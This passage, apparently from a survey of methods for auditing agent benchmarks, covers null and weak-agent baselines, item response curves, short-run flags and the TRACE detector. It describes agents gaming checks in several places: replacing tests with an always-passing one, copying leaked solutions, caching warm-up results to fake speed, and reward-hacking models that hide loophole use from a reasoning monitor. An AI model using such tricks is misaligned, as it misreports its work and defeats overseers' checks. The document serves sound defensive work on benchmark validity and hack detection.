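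A do-nothing control is harder to apply when the starting point isn't fixed. Multi-step SWE has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each, and every step begins with the code the agent wrote for the previous one. Zeng and colleagues test each step's new requirements with cases that the previous step's code fails, so an agent that leaves the code unchanged gets no credit. When a step requires faster code, the agent has to beat the speedup of a reference solution, which unchanged code can't do.

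### Faults that an idle agent can't find

A failed null run shows only that the agent's particular behavior doesn't pass. In the shop example, the checker only counts the lines in report.csv. It fails the untouched container, where the file doesn't exist yet, and passes the reference solution. A constant-output agent that wrote the region names with a zero beside each would expose the fault, but someone has to think of writing that agent.

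Even a varied set of fixed submissions tests for only some of the possible faults. Zhang and colleagues tried five submissions on each of 400 entries in BFCL, a benchmark in which models write calls to software functions. The scorer they tested accepted every correct call and rejected every call with corrupted values, invented content, a wrong function name or empty arguments. But it compares each call with a specification and doesn't run it, so these results don't show that an accepted call would have worked.

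An idle agent also won't expose tests that agents can tamper with, because it never touches the test files. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but agents could overwrite the contents without the password. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

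Reflection used other methods for faults of this kind. It deleted later code history and leftover files that might expose the reference solution. For tasks with removed features, it had agents search for surviving traces of the missing code and try to pass with them. Another agent wrote incomplete or incorrect solutions to see whether the tests would accept them. Both checks need an agent that can read files and write code, but not always a strong one.

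## Passes by small or otherwise weak models

A weak agent can expose faults that an idle one does not, because it can open files, write code and run tests. But its pass points to a fault only if the agent should have been unable to solve the task properly. Weakness therefore depends on the task, since a model that writes poor code may handle flight bookings well. An agent counts as weak for a task if its results elsewhere predict that it will rarely pass.

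A model's parameter count is no substitute for those results. *Mingbird* (2026) compares a new harness for small open models with three existing ones, over 288 runs by models of about 2 to 35 billion parameters. In each existing harness, between 23 and 44 of the 72 runs ended below half credit without a crash or a timeout. In Mingbird, only 4 runs ended below half credit. Its developers were testing their own product, but the difference has a plausible cause. Mingbird blocks a model from finishing while a required file is missing or a test fails, and it blocked at least one such attempt in each of 40 runs. A large model can also do badly for reasons unrelated to its ability. In one of the other harnesses, the largest model scored zero in 14 of 18 runs, typically after about 27 seconds, because the software exited without running the task.

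The smallest model made 54 of these runs in the existing harnesses. It scored exactly zero in 31 of them, and 53 ended within the first two minutes of the ninety allowed. An agent that gives up this early behaves almost like a null agent, so its failure is very little evidence that a task has no leaked answer or permissive test.

### Smaller, older and deprived models

A small current model is the cheapest weak agent, so a team can afford to run it many times on every task. But it may have been trained on much the same data as the larger models in its family. If that data included the benchmark's answers, or the public bug report a task was based on, the small model can pass from memory even when nothing in the task's files is wrong.

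An older model can't have memorised the benchmark if its training ended before the benchmark came out, although it may know the older material the tasks came from. But it may never have learned to use a modern harness. It may then fail every task, sound or leaky, for the same reason as the models that quit within two minutes.

Another option is to run a capable model without something the task should require, such as a tool, a file or the instruction. This avoids having to estimate the agent's ability from past results, because ability can't make up for what was withheld.

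Choosing what to withhold takes care. If the orders file in the shop example is missing, a good programmer might still guess from the code of report.py that bracketed refunds make it crash, and a repair based on that guess would be a fair pass. If the script is missing too, the agent would know neither the layout of the orders nor the format of the report, so a pass would almost certainly come from a leaked copy or from a checker that ignores the totals. Results are harder to interpret when the instruction is withheld, because an agent that finds a crashing script may repair it without being told to.

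### Partial-input baselines

Several years before agent benchmarks became common, researchers tested language datasets with models given only part of the input. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A system that reads only the hypothesis should do no better than chance.

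In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that performed well using only the hypotheses. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the correct labels. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction contained the word "not", and the neutral hypothesis added that she was selling them to provide for her family. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Poliak and colleagues also published a hypothesis-only baseline in 2018.

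*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports hypothesis-only accuracy on an evaluation set from SNLI, one of the main inference datasets. A classifier that only looks at which words occur scored 64%, and BERT, a small neural language model, scored 72%. With three labels, guessing would score about 33%. Hypothesis-only accuracy was also high when language models had written the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on such hypotheses did much better on other model-written datasets than on SNLI, which suggests that different models leave similar clues. This is relevant to agent benchmarks because language models now write many of the tasks.

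The method spread to other fields. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) cites work by Kaushik and Lipton in which reading-comprehension systems that saw only part of the input beat the best existing models on several datasets. In *Shifting the Baseline* (2018), Thomason and colleagues tested systems that received only one kind of input on visual navigation and question answering. Navigation is the closest precedent for agent tasks, because the system has to act. If an agent that can't see reaches its destination as often as one that can, the routes must be predictable from something other than the view.

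*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies models that judge where a failed agent run went wrong, points out that a successful baseline of this kind proves that a clue exists, but a model with the full input may not use it. To test whether a judge follows a clue, the paper moves the clue within the record of the run, leaves the real error in place, and checks whether the judge's answer changes. Similarly, if a deprived model passes an agent task, the task is leaky, but agents that had everything they needed may still have passed it by doing the work.

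An unsuccessful baseline proves even less. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng and colleagues hid the label in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. In a simplified version with two labels, suppose each sentence ends in "red" or "blue", and the label is "yes" whenever the colours match. Each colour then appears equally often with each label, so a system has to read both sentences to do better than guessing, but it can get every answer right without understanding either. In the most extreme version of the researchers' dataset, neither single-sentence baseline could beat chance, while a model given both sentences could get every answer right.

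A leak in an agent task can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the container in the shop example holds finished reports for twelve versions of the orders file, and the instruction mentions which version the shop uses. An agent without the instruction fails because it doesn't know which report to copy, and an agent without the files fails because it has nothing to copy. But any agent that has the complete task can pass by copying the right report.

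### The item response curve

Withholding information works only if every honest route needs the missing piece. In other cases, one has to estimate how likely the weak agent was to pass. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, has a standard formula for this:

P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope a sets how sharply the chance of a pass changes with ability near b. The floor c is the chance of a pass for an agent of extremely low ability, and the ceiling d is the chance for one of extremely high ability. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Analysts often set the scale so that the agents' abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

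If the slope is positive and the ceiling d is above the floor c, the formula gives an S-shaped curve that rises from c to d as ability grows. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is halfway between c and d. In a sound question with four options, c is about 0.25 because a random guess is right a quarter of the time, but in a sound agent task with an open-ended result it should be close to 0. A floor of 0.25 is therefore suspicious in an agent benchmark, because it means that agents with almost no relevant ability pass one time in four.

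A negative slope means that weaker agents pass more often than stronger ones. This would happen in the shop example if the author had calculated the expected totals with a script that skips refunds. A careless agent that also skips them would pass, and a careful one would fail. A positive slope with a ceiling below the floor can produce the same curve, because swapping c and d and reversing the sign of a leaves the formula's value unchanged.

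An agent with θ = −1, one standard deviation below average, has about a 1.1% chance per attempt of passing a task with a = 1.5, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 1. Here −a(θ − b) is 4.5 and exp(4.5) is about 90, so the chance of a pass is about 1/91. The chance of at least three passes in five independent attempts is about 1 in 77,000. If the floor were 0.5 instead of 0, the agent would pass about half its attempts, and the chance of at least three passes in five would be about 51%. At least three passes would therefore favour the raised floor over the sound task by a likelihood ratio of about 39,000.

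### Errors in the estimate

That ratio assumes that every number in the formula is right. One reason to doubt them is that the formula gives each model a single ability for every task, but models have uneven skills. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted curves to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks of fixed questions, then let each model's ability vary between groups of questions. For reward models, which score other models' answers, ability on a group typically differed from the model's own average by 0.2 to 0.5. If the agent in the example had an ability of −0.5 on this kind of task instead of −1, its chance per attempt would double to 2.3%, and three passes in five would have a chance of about 1 in 8,500, which is still surprising but nine times as likely as before. A tool-using agent could have larger gaps between its skills than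 those reward models did.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the agent does the same thing every time, the chance of three or more passes is the same 1.1% as for a single pass.

Having too few agents causes a different problem. Each task has four numbers to estimate, and a benchmark that runs a dozen agents once each has only twelve passes or failures per task to estimate them from. If all twelve agents are strong, these results contain almost no information about the floor.

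Land and Bikel measured how the number of models affects their method, which ranks questions by how likely the stored answer is to be wrong. With all 114 models, 98 of the top 100 questions had wrong stored answers, excluding questions with no single best answer. The share fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with 7. With 7 models, counting how many missed the stored answer did slightly better, at 75%.

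Finally, a suspect task can distort the estimates used to detect it. Suppose a pilot has ten tasks, three of them leaky, and a weak agent passes only those three. Those passes raise the agent's ability estimate, and the three tasks' difficulty estimates fall because agents keep passing them. In the fitted model, the weak agent may then look like an average one that passed three easy tasks, so none of its results would seem surprising.

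Land and Bikel reduced this circularity by first estimating the models' abilities from only the questions that better models tend to get right. To select these questions, they compared the results on each one with the models' accuracy on the remaining questions in its group. This step excluded 97% of the questions for which they later found an inverted curve. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted a separate curve to every question, including the excluded ones. Analysts of agent benchmarks could do the same, although excluding suspect tasks is harder when a benchmark has only a hundred tasks.

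### What two audits of fixed questions found

Both audits in this subsection cover fixed question sets with stored answers. They don't cover containers, multi-step runs or agent checkers, so their error rates don't apply to agent benchmarks.

Land and Bikel looked for inverted curves by fitting each question twice, once with the ceiling d fixed at 1 and once at 0, rather than by allowing negative slopes. A ceiling of 0 makes the curve fall from the floor towards zero as ability rises. If that curve fits the results better, stronger models give the stored answer less often, and that answer may be wrong.

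They flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions they fitted curves to. Of these, 81% had a wrong stored answer or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the top 200, excluding questions with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong stored answer. In one case, the stored preference was for a reply on Japanese business etiquette that said women were expected to lead meetings. These judgments were made by GPT-5.4 after it read other models' arguments, not by humans. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but GPT-5.4 could still share mistakes with the remaining models.

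An inverted curve can also come from a sound question. Land and Bikel treated the answers in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as correct because experts had written and validated them. Six of the 165 fitted questions were still flagged, because weaker models answered them almost at random while stronger models chose the same plausible wrong option. The agent equivalent would be a hard task with a plausible wrong approach, where a weak agent sometimes passes because it isn't skilled enough to pursue that approach.

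A surprising pass can also reflect a fault in the model rather than in the question. One 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the stored answer on 78% of the flagged preference questions, compared with 38% for other reward models. Land and Bikel suspect that it was trained on overlapping data or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but they couldn't inspect its training data. If a small agent passes tasks that comparable agents fail, it makes sense to check its training data before rewriting the tasks.

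Before fitting, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions that all the generative models had answered in the same way, mostly correctly, because they could not fit a curve to a question without variation. The same step would remove an agent task so leaky that every agent passes it, which is the method's most serious limitation for finding leaks. Someone would have to list such tasks separately and check whether the weakest agents should have been able to pass them.

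In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at floors instead. They used a neural network to estimate all four task parameters from the results of 12 models on 41,871 questions in 11 benchmarks. Four of the models were deliberately weak, including ones with 2 and 3 billion parameters. Many questions had unusually high floors, which the researchers took as a sign that some questions or answers might have been in the models' training data. They also noted that the multiple-choice format may explain the generally high floors in three of the benchmarks.

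The evidence for contamination is weak. Only four of the models provide much information about the low end of each curve, and if all four answer a question correctly, it may have a high floor or simply be easy. When Zhou and colleagues refitted the network to random subsets of the questions, the estimated floors stayed fairly stable, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.88. The floors therefore don't depend much on which other questions are in the set, but they might change with a different dozen models. A high floor is a reason to look at the question, and perhaps to search for it in public training data.

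### Predicting what coding agents should pass

For agents, the nearest equivalent is *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026), which uses public results from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and GSO, where agents have to make programs faster. It treats an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the model and one for the harness. This can be used to predict how a model will do in a harness it hasn't been tried with, as long as both have appeared in other combinations.

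They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For new combinations of known models and harnesses, the AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench. Using only each task's average pass rate gave 0.852 and 0.839. These results support measuring weakness by model and harness together. But AUC only measures ranking, so a method could rank every run correctly and still predict a 1% chance of passing for runs that pass 5% of the time. That error would ruin the calculation with three passes in five.

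Ge and colleagues built the method to reduce the cost of evaluations rather than to find faulty tasks. Their formula has no floor, no ceiling below 1 and no separate slope for each task. If weak agents keep passing a leaky task, the formula can account for it only by lowering the task's estimated difficulty, so the task looks easy rather than leaky.

They also predicted the difficulty of tasks that no agent had attempted, using the problem statement, code, tests and reference solution. These predictions don't depend on which agents later pass a task, so they could help identify tasks that look hard but that weak agents pass easily. Used alone, they would give many false alarms. The AUC for new tasks was 0.84 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.72 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate, and 0.79 on Terminal-Bench, compared with 0.73. For an entirely new benchmark,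 where designers most need predictions because no one has run the tasks yet, the best predictors reached only 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO.

### Two finds in agent benchmarks

Simply comparing scores with expectations has already exposed leaks in agent tasks. Zhu and colleagues found the open server in CVE-Bench this way. The agents' consistent passes were suspicious because the attack was supposed to be difficult, whether or not the agents were weak in general.

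The advice to inspect outliers in pilot runs also covers tasks that were expected to be easy but that agents consistently fail, since these may be impossible. To use it, a designer has to write down each task's expected difficulty before the pilot, because afterwards it is too tempting to decide that any task with many passes was always easy.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, describe a case in which a model, rather than a person, had recorded an expectation. They had Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, write benchmarks of ten tasks each and revise them over ten rounds. In every round, Muse Spark and the much weaker Muse Glimmer attempted the tasks. Muse Spark also reviewed the benchmark for validity.

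In one set of tasks, agents had to judge whether a scientist's rebuttal resolved a reviewer's complaint about a paper. Baseline agents scored at or near the maximum, although their expected score in the specification was below 0.6. The model reviewer traced this to files that were supposed to contain only neutral tables and figures. One file included a note that its table did not contain two systems "as requested", so an agent could tell that the rebuttal had fallen short without comparing the table with the complaint. The harness's usual test, which required the reference solution to score at least 0.9, had not caught the leak.

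High scores had a different explanation in another set of tasks, where agents had to fix bugs in machine-learning code. On two of these tasks, Muse Spark scored 1.0 and Muse Glimmer scored between 0.875 and 1.0. The reviewer pointed out that both bugs were well-known mistakes with published solutions, which the models had probably memorised. One was a failure to reset the gradients between training steps. Recognising a common bug is a real skill, so these tasks may be too easy without leaking their solutions. A reviewer couldn't tell this case from the leaked notes by Muse Glimmer's scores alone.

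In the same study, Muse Glimmer scored 51.2 out of 100 on the version of the rebuttal benchmark selected after detailed human guidance, and the stronger Muse Spark scored 43.5. This apparent negative slope is misleading because the researchers had selected the version with the lowest Muse Spark score among those that passed review, and each model had attempted each of the ten tasks only once. They were therefore more likely to choose a version on which Muse Spark had been unlucky, while nothing in the selection favoured bad luck for Muse Glimmer. Fresh runs of both models on the selected tasks would show how much of the gap was due to selection.

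## Runs too short to have done the work

A strong agent's pass can be as suspicious as a weak agent's if the agent did almost no work. Even the best agent has to get the information its answer depends on and produce what the task asks for. If it passes a day-long engineering task in three commands, either the task was much smaller than its author thought or the agent didn't do it.

A short-run flag marks passing runs that seem too short for the agent to have done the work. Evaluators have to choose the cutoff, which they can base on what the task logically requires, other passing runs of the same task, or the reference solution.

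### Passing without a necessary step

The strictest standard is whether a run, whatever its length, contains something that every legitimate run must contain. If the answer depends on a file and the agent never saw its contents, the agent got the answer some other way. This is like a partial-input baseline, except that the agent skipped the input on its own.

The rule has to cover output as well as input. In July 2026, Shao and colleagues reported that an empty submission had received full credit on a WildClawBench task to summarise a book chapter. The agent opened the chapter and then stopped without writing anything. The harness's validity check marked the submission as invalid, but the scorer credited it anyway. The rule would have caught this run only if it required the agent to write something, not just open the chapter. A null agent would presumably have received the same marks, since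 its submission would also have been empty.

Two runs in the data of Sahoo and colleagues passed a SWE-bench Verified task that calls for a repair to Requests, a Python library, but neither run edited the library. GPT-5.3-Codex took 6 steps, in which it looked through the files and wrote a script to reproduce the bug. GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching files. The tests should fail on unrepaired code, so neither run should have passed.

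Sahoo and colleagues present these runs as examples of poor process, but the runs may also be evidence of a faulty task. If the records are complete, the tests accepted unrepaired code. If the agents changed the code in a way the analysis didn't recognise, the task may be sound. Running the tests on the untouched library several times would help decide between these explanations. Run length would have been a poor guide here, because 34 steps is not short.

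This standard gives false alarms when the rule names a particular action instead of the information the agent needs. In the shop example, a rule that the agent must open orders.csv could flag a legitimate run, because the error message from the crash could show the bracketed number that caused it, and a good programmer could repair the script from that alone. A better rule is that the agent must have seen a bracketed refund, whether in the file, in a search result or in an error message. Someone who understands the task has to write such a rule, and it still misses an agent that looks at the refunds and then copies the author's repaired script.

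The missing step can also be a kind of work, such as a search, rather than a file. One task in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, asks for a sorting network for 16 inputs, which is a fixed list of comparisons that puts any 16 values in order. The agent should search for a network with as few comparisons as possible. Shao and colleagues describe a run in which the agent submitted a published network of 60 comparisons and received full marks, though the record contains no search. The network was correct, but the run only showed that the agent could reproduce a known result.

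### Comparing a run with other passes

If several agents have passed a task, a program can look for unusually short runs without knowing anything about the work. A suitable score is

z = (ln L − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here L is the length of the run, m is the median of ln L over all passing runs, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the log lengths from m. The factor 1.4826 puts the score on the same scale as standard deviations if the log lengths follow a normal distribution.

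In an invented example, nine runs pass the shop task in 3, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 25, 28 and 40 steps. The median is 20 steps and the MAD of the log step counts is 0.223, so the 3-step run scores −1.90/0.33, or about −5.7. The 14-step run scores −1.1, so a cutoff of −3 flags only the 3-step run. The ordinary score, which uses the mean and standard deviation of the raw step counts, would give the 3-step run only −1.7. This is because raw lengths can't fall below zero, which limits how far a short run can be below the mean, and because the 3-step and 40-step runs both inflate the standard deviation.

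This method finds unusual runs, so it can miss a leaky task if most agents use the leak. If seven of the nine agents had copied the leaked script in 3 to 5 steps, the typical run would be short and the two runs that did the work would look unusually long. The method works best when few agents find the shortcut, but a bad leak may be one that every agent finds.

Honest runs also vary a lot in length. For the Requests task, Sahoo and colleagues describe five passing runs with 4, 6, 11, 28 and 34 steps. The spread is so wide that the 4-step run scores only −0.7. In that run, the agent made a targeted edit and stopped without testing it. The run they rated highest took 11 steps, in which GPT-4o found the faulty call, repaired it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its changes.

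### What to count

A run's length can be measured in steps, tokens or minutes, but none of these measures work directly. One agent may read five files in a single turn with parallel tool calls, while another reads them one at a time. The harness also affects the number of turns. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports that Terminus-2, the standard harness for Terminal-Bench, requires the agent to declare in two consecutive turns that it has finished. Even an agent that does nothing therefore needs two turns.

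Token counts include reasoning as well as commands, but some developers hide their models' reasoning or release only a summary, so a log with three short commands may omit thousands of tokens of planning. If the provider reports how many tokens it charged for, that total is a better measure of the run's length than the visible text. A run's time in minutes also depends on how busy the servers are and how long each command takes.

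Some models are also more verbose than others. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) finds that cost differences between models in the same harness mostly reflect token prices and verbosity, not ability. Comparing runs by the same model in the same harness would therefore be safer, although many benchmarks have too few passes for that.

The submitted program's own running time can also be a clue. In a test that Shao and colleagues constructed, an agent had to write a fast routine for distributing work inside a language model. The benchmark ran the routine on some inputs to warm up and then timed it on the same inputs. The agent's program stored its results during the warm-up, so the timed run only had to look them up. That took about 0.009 milliseconds, far less than any real implementation would need. The code looked like ordinary caching, so the implausible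 time was the best sign that something was wrong.

### Comparing a run with the reference solution

The reference solution's length is a convenient standard for run length because it is available before any agent has passed, but it can understate the work an honest agent must do. The solution's author already knew the answer. In the shop example, the reference is a single edit, while an honest agent first has to run the script, read the error and look for its cause. Copying a leaked script takes at least one command, so a run that does this is no shorter than the reference.

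Other references are padded. They may install software that is already there, print progress messages, or use a hundred lines for something one library call could do. A run that skips all this can be far shorter than the reference and still do the whole job. Sahoo and colleagues report a similar case, in which the reference for a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, had 53 steps, but GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced the bug, fixed it and confirmed the fix in 14. They built their references from agents' passing runs instead of the task author's solution, so even a reference taken from an actual run can be much longer than necessary.

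There is also evidence that authors' solutions often aren't the best in other respects. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which the checker compares a measured quantity, such as the speed of a database query, with a threshold. 69% of passing runs beat the author's solution on that quantity. This is about the quality of the result, not the length of the run, but if agents often improve on the author's result, there is little reason to think they can't also find a shorter route.

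The table applies the three standards to four more invented runs of the shop task. The first standard flags any run in which the agent never saw a bracketed refund. The second uses the nine runs above and a cutoff of −3. The third flags any run with fewer commands than the reference.

| Run | Earned? | Necessary step missing | Much shorter than other passes | Shorter than the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
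| Finds the leaked script at once and copies it (3 steps) | No | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Sees the refund in the error message and fixes the line (4 steps) | Yes | No flag | Flag | No flag |
| Studies the crash, searches the container, then copies the leaked script (25 steps) | No | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Makes the script skip refunds, and a permissive checker accepts it (18 steps) | No | No flag | No flag | No flag |

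All three standards miss the last two runs. The third agent took as long to find the leak as an honest repair would have taken. The fourth agent had to diagnose the same crash as an honest agent and only wrote a different line to fix it. In general, short-run flags are better at finding trivial specifications and exposed answers than at finding a checker that accepts a plausible but wrong repair.

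### Response times in human exams

Exam researchers faced the same problem with people, who also work at different speeds. Van der Linden and Guo (2008), in *Bayesian Procedures for Identifying Aberrant Response-Time Patterns in Adaptive Testing*, used data from the Graduate Management Admission Council, which runs an admissions test for business schools. Van der Linden and Guo separated the speed at which a person works from the time that a question requires. Their model assumes that the logarithm of the response time follows a normal distribution, and an unusual time gets a score like this:

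z = α × (ln t − (β − τ))

In this formula, t is the time the person took, β is the time the question usually requires (on the log scale), and τ is the person's speed. The parameter α is larger for questions on which people's times vary less. *Detecting Aberrant Behavior in CAT*, a presentation on computerised adaptive testing, calls β time intensity, τ person speed and α time discrimination.

If a question usually takes 60 seconds and α = 2, someone of average speed who answers in 10 seconds scores 2 × ln(10/60), or about −3.6, which is very unusual. For someone who generally works three times as fast, the expected time is 20 seconds, so the same 10-second answer scores only about −1.4.

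Very fast answers on a test can come from prior knowledge of the questions or from rapid guessing, which often happens when people run out of time at the end (Marianti, Fox and colleagues, 2014, *Testing for aberrant behavior in response time modeling*). Wise and Kong (2005) treated them as a sign that the test taker was guessing instead of trying to solve the question. Checking whether the answers are right helps to tell the two causes apart, because people who guess are often wrong and people who have seen the questions before are usually right. It therefore helps to combine response times with a model of right and wrong answers, as van der Linden and Guo did in a second procedure. Since guesses rarely pass an open-ended agent task, a fast pass on one is more likely to come from prior knowledge, a leak or an easy task.

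The same methods can flag questions as well as people. Qian et al. (2016) applied a response-time model to two large licensing exams to look for test takers who had prior knowledge and for questions that might have leaked. Exams often reuse questions, so a leaked one can keep doing damage, and a benchmark reuses all its tasks on every run.

For agents, τ would be the usual brevity of a model in a particular harness, and β the usual length of a task. A terse model would then not be flagged on every task it passes. In an exam, a leaked question usually reaches only some of the test takers, and the others show how long it really takes. But a stray answer file in a container is available to every agent, and if most of them use it, β will be low and no run will look too fast. Evaluators would then have to predict the length from something other than runs of that task, such as the instruction,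 much as Ge and colleagues predicted difficulty for tasks that no agent had attempted.

### TRACE: how early the answer is ready

A model can also hide a shortcut by writing a long justification for an answer that it already has. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, therefore measure how much of the written reasoning the model needed. Their method is called TRACE, for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, where AUC stands for "area under the curve". (This curve shows rewards and has nothing to do with the AUC for ranking predictions.)

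The method cuts the model's reasoning at several points, adds a marker that ends the reasoning, and forces the model to answer. On maths problems, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and recorded the share that received the reward. On programming problems, they took one answer at each cut and recorded the share of tests it passed, or gave it full marks if it exploited a fault planted in the scoring. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of expected reward against the share of reasoning kept.

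Here are two invented responses, each cut at five points:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward, first response | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Reward, second response | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.325 |

The area is the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring rewards, each multiplied by the width of 0.25. This gives 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.95 + 1 + 1) = 0.95 for the first response and 0.25 × (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.35 + 0.75) = 0.325 for the second. Both responses end with the full reward, but in the first the model could usually have answered before it wrote anything.

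#### Planted loopholes and counterfactual labels

To test the method, Wang and colleagues planted two kinds of loophole, leaked answers and permissive checkers. They leaked the maths answers by putting each one in front of its question, where it looked like a problem number. In the programming tasks, they included the solution in the prompt and told the model not to use it, and to admit to cheating if it did. The permissive maths checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and the programming checker accepted any program that contained the word "else".

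They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train small language models with and without the loopholes. They counted a model as a "hacking model" once it earned more reward with the loophole than a model trained without one.

In one example, a horse earns and pays carrots as it moves around a chessboard. The question began with "0.", which looked like a question number but was the answer. The model calculated a net gain of 2 carrots, then said the horse would always pay more than it earned and answered 0. A reader who didn't know the answer was in the question might take this for a clumsy correction.

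Many responses looked innocent, so the researchers used counterfactual tests to decide which ones had used a loophole, rather than relying on reading them. For a leaked answer, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. For a permissive checker, they regraded the same response with the loophole closed. They counted a response as hacking if it received the reward only because of the loophole.

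The wrong hint is a stricter test than removing the hint, because a model that relies on hints will tend to follow it to the wrong answer. Benchmark designers could use the same idea to confirm a suspected leak. In the shop example, they could alter the leaked script to add 7 to every total. If an agent then reports totals that are wrong by exactly 7 in every region, the agent almost certainly copied the script.

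#### Detection results

TRACE needs a threshold because honest responses also score above zero. Wang and colleagues used the model's average score before training, assuming that it did not yet exploit loopholes. Any response that scores higher counts as hacking.

They compared this rule with a monitor, a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of a shortcut. The monitor had 72 billion parameters for maths and 32 billion for programming, while the named Qwen2.5 models under test had between 1.5 and 14 billion. In the main comparison, limited to responses that had received the full reward, the researchers report that the rule achieved gains over the monitor of more than 65% in maths and more than 30% in programming, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect detection.

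In another test, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with leaked answers and gave it questions with and without the leak. TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in maths, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In programming, TRACE reached only 0.6, but the monitor stayed below 0.1. In a more realistic version, either about 25% of the training data had leaked answers or 50% used the permissive checker. TRACE quickly rose above 0.8 in both cases, and the monitor stayed lower.

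The monitor did especially badly when the maths checker accepted negative numbers. A model could reason normally and add a minus sign at the end, leaving almost nothing suspicious in its reasoning. But when forced to answer early, the model already gave negative numbers. The monitor did better when the model had to do some work to use the leaked answer. In one experiment, the hint was a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, so the model had to write out steps that the 72-billion-parameter monitor could recognise.

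During training, the length of the reasoning changed in much the same way for models that exploited the loophole and those that didn't, while the TRACE score rose sharply only for the former. This is a serious problem for flags based on token counts, because a model that uses a leaked answer can still write as much as one that doesn't. The result is weaker evidence against flags based on step counts, since these models wrote a single response and had no tools.

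#### Finding the loophole from the scores

Wang and colleagues also used TRACE, which labels responses, to look for a fault in the data. They took a model trained on a mixture of sound and leaky questions and split its responses into two clusters using only their TRACE scores. When they asked another language model how the clusters differed, it identified the leak, which was that answers were disguised as problem numbers. It didn't find the leak when they formed the groups from the monitor's labels instead.

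The prompt stated that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, which is where the researchers had put the answers, so this was not quite a search for an unknown fault. The experiment shows that the clusters separated the two kinds of question well enough to confirm a leak that had already been described. A fairer test would leave out the description and use a leak the researchers didn't know about.

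#### Limits of the method

A high TRACE score means the model didn't need most of its reasoning, but a leak is only one possible cause. The score is also high when a model knows the answer to an easy question at once but keeps writing, which is called overthinking. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring overthinking on clean questions before and after training and adjusting the threshold, but leave this for later work. Closed-ended questions cause a related problem. On multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles with few possible answers, Wang and colleagues found that models relied less on their written reasoning, probably because the models could guess from the options.

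The threshold fails in the other direction if the original model already uses leaks, because its average score is then higher and later shortcuts are harder to detect. TRACE also needs reasoning that it can cut. In one programming setting, the smallest model learned to skip its reasoning, so the researchers had to leave that model out. For the same reason, outsiders can't use the method on a model whose developer hides its reasoning.

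The TRACE experiments used simple, planted loopholes and small models, with no long runs involving tools. A version for agents might save a copy of the container after each step and run the checker on every copy. An agent that copied the leaked script in the shop example would pass from its second or third step onward. This would show when the files became correct, but not when the agent knew how to correct them. Restarting the agent from each copy and telling it to finish quickly would be closer to TRACE. Wang and colleagues propose a similar change for complex loopholes, where the model would wrap up its reasoning instead of answering immediately, but they have not tested it.

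### Poor runs that are not short

The "lucky passes" of Sahoo and colleagues show that a poor process need not be a short one. Their program AgentLens labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. It sorts the 122 lucky passes into five groups by signs such as their length, wasted steps and lack of verification:

| Group | Runs | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
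| Minimal edit without verification | 19 | 3.2 |
| Incomplete repair | 41 | 12.1 |
| Valid but different approach | 15 | 15.5 |
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | 35.6 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 |

Only the first group consists of very short runs. In the largest group, more than half of the average run was wasted effort. The 15 runs with a different approach are arguably not poor, and excluding them lowers the share of lucky passes from 10.7% to 9.4%.

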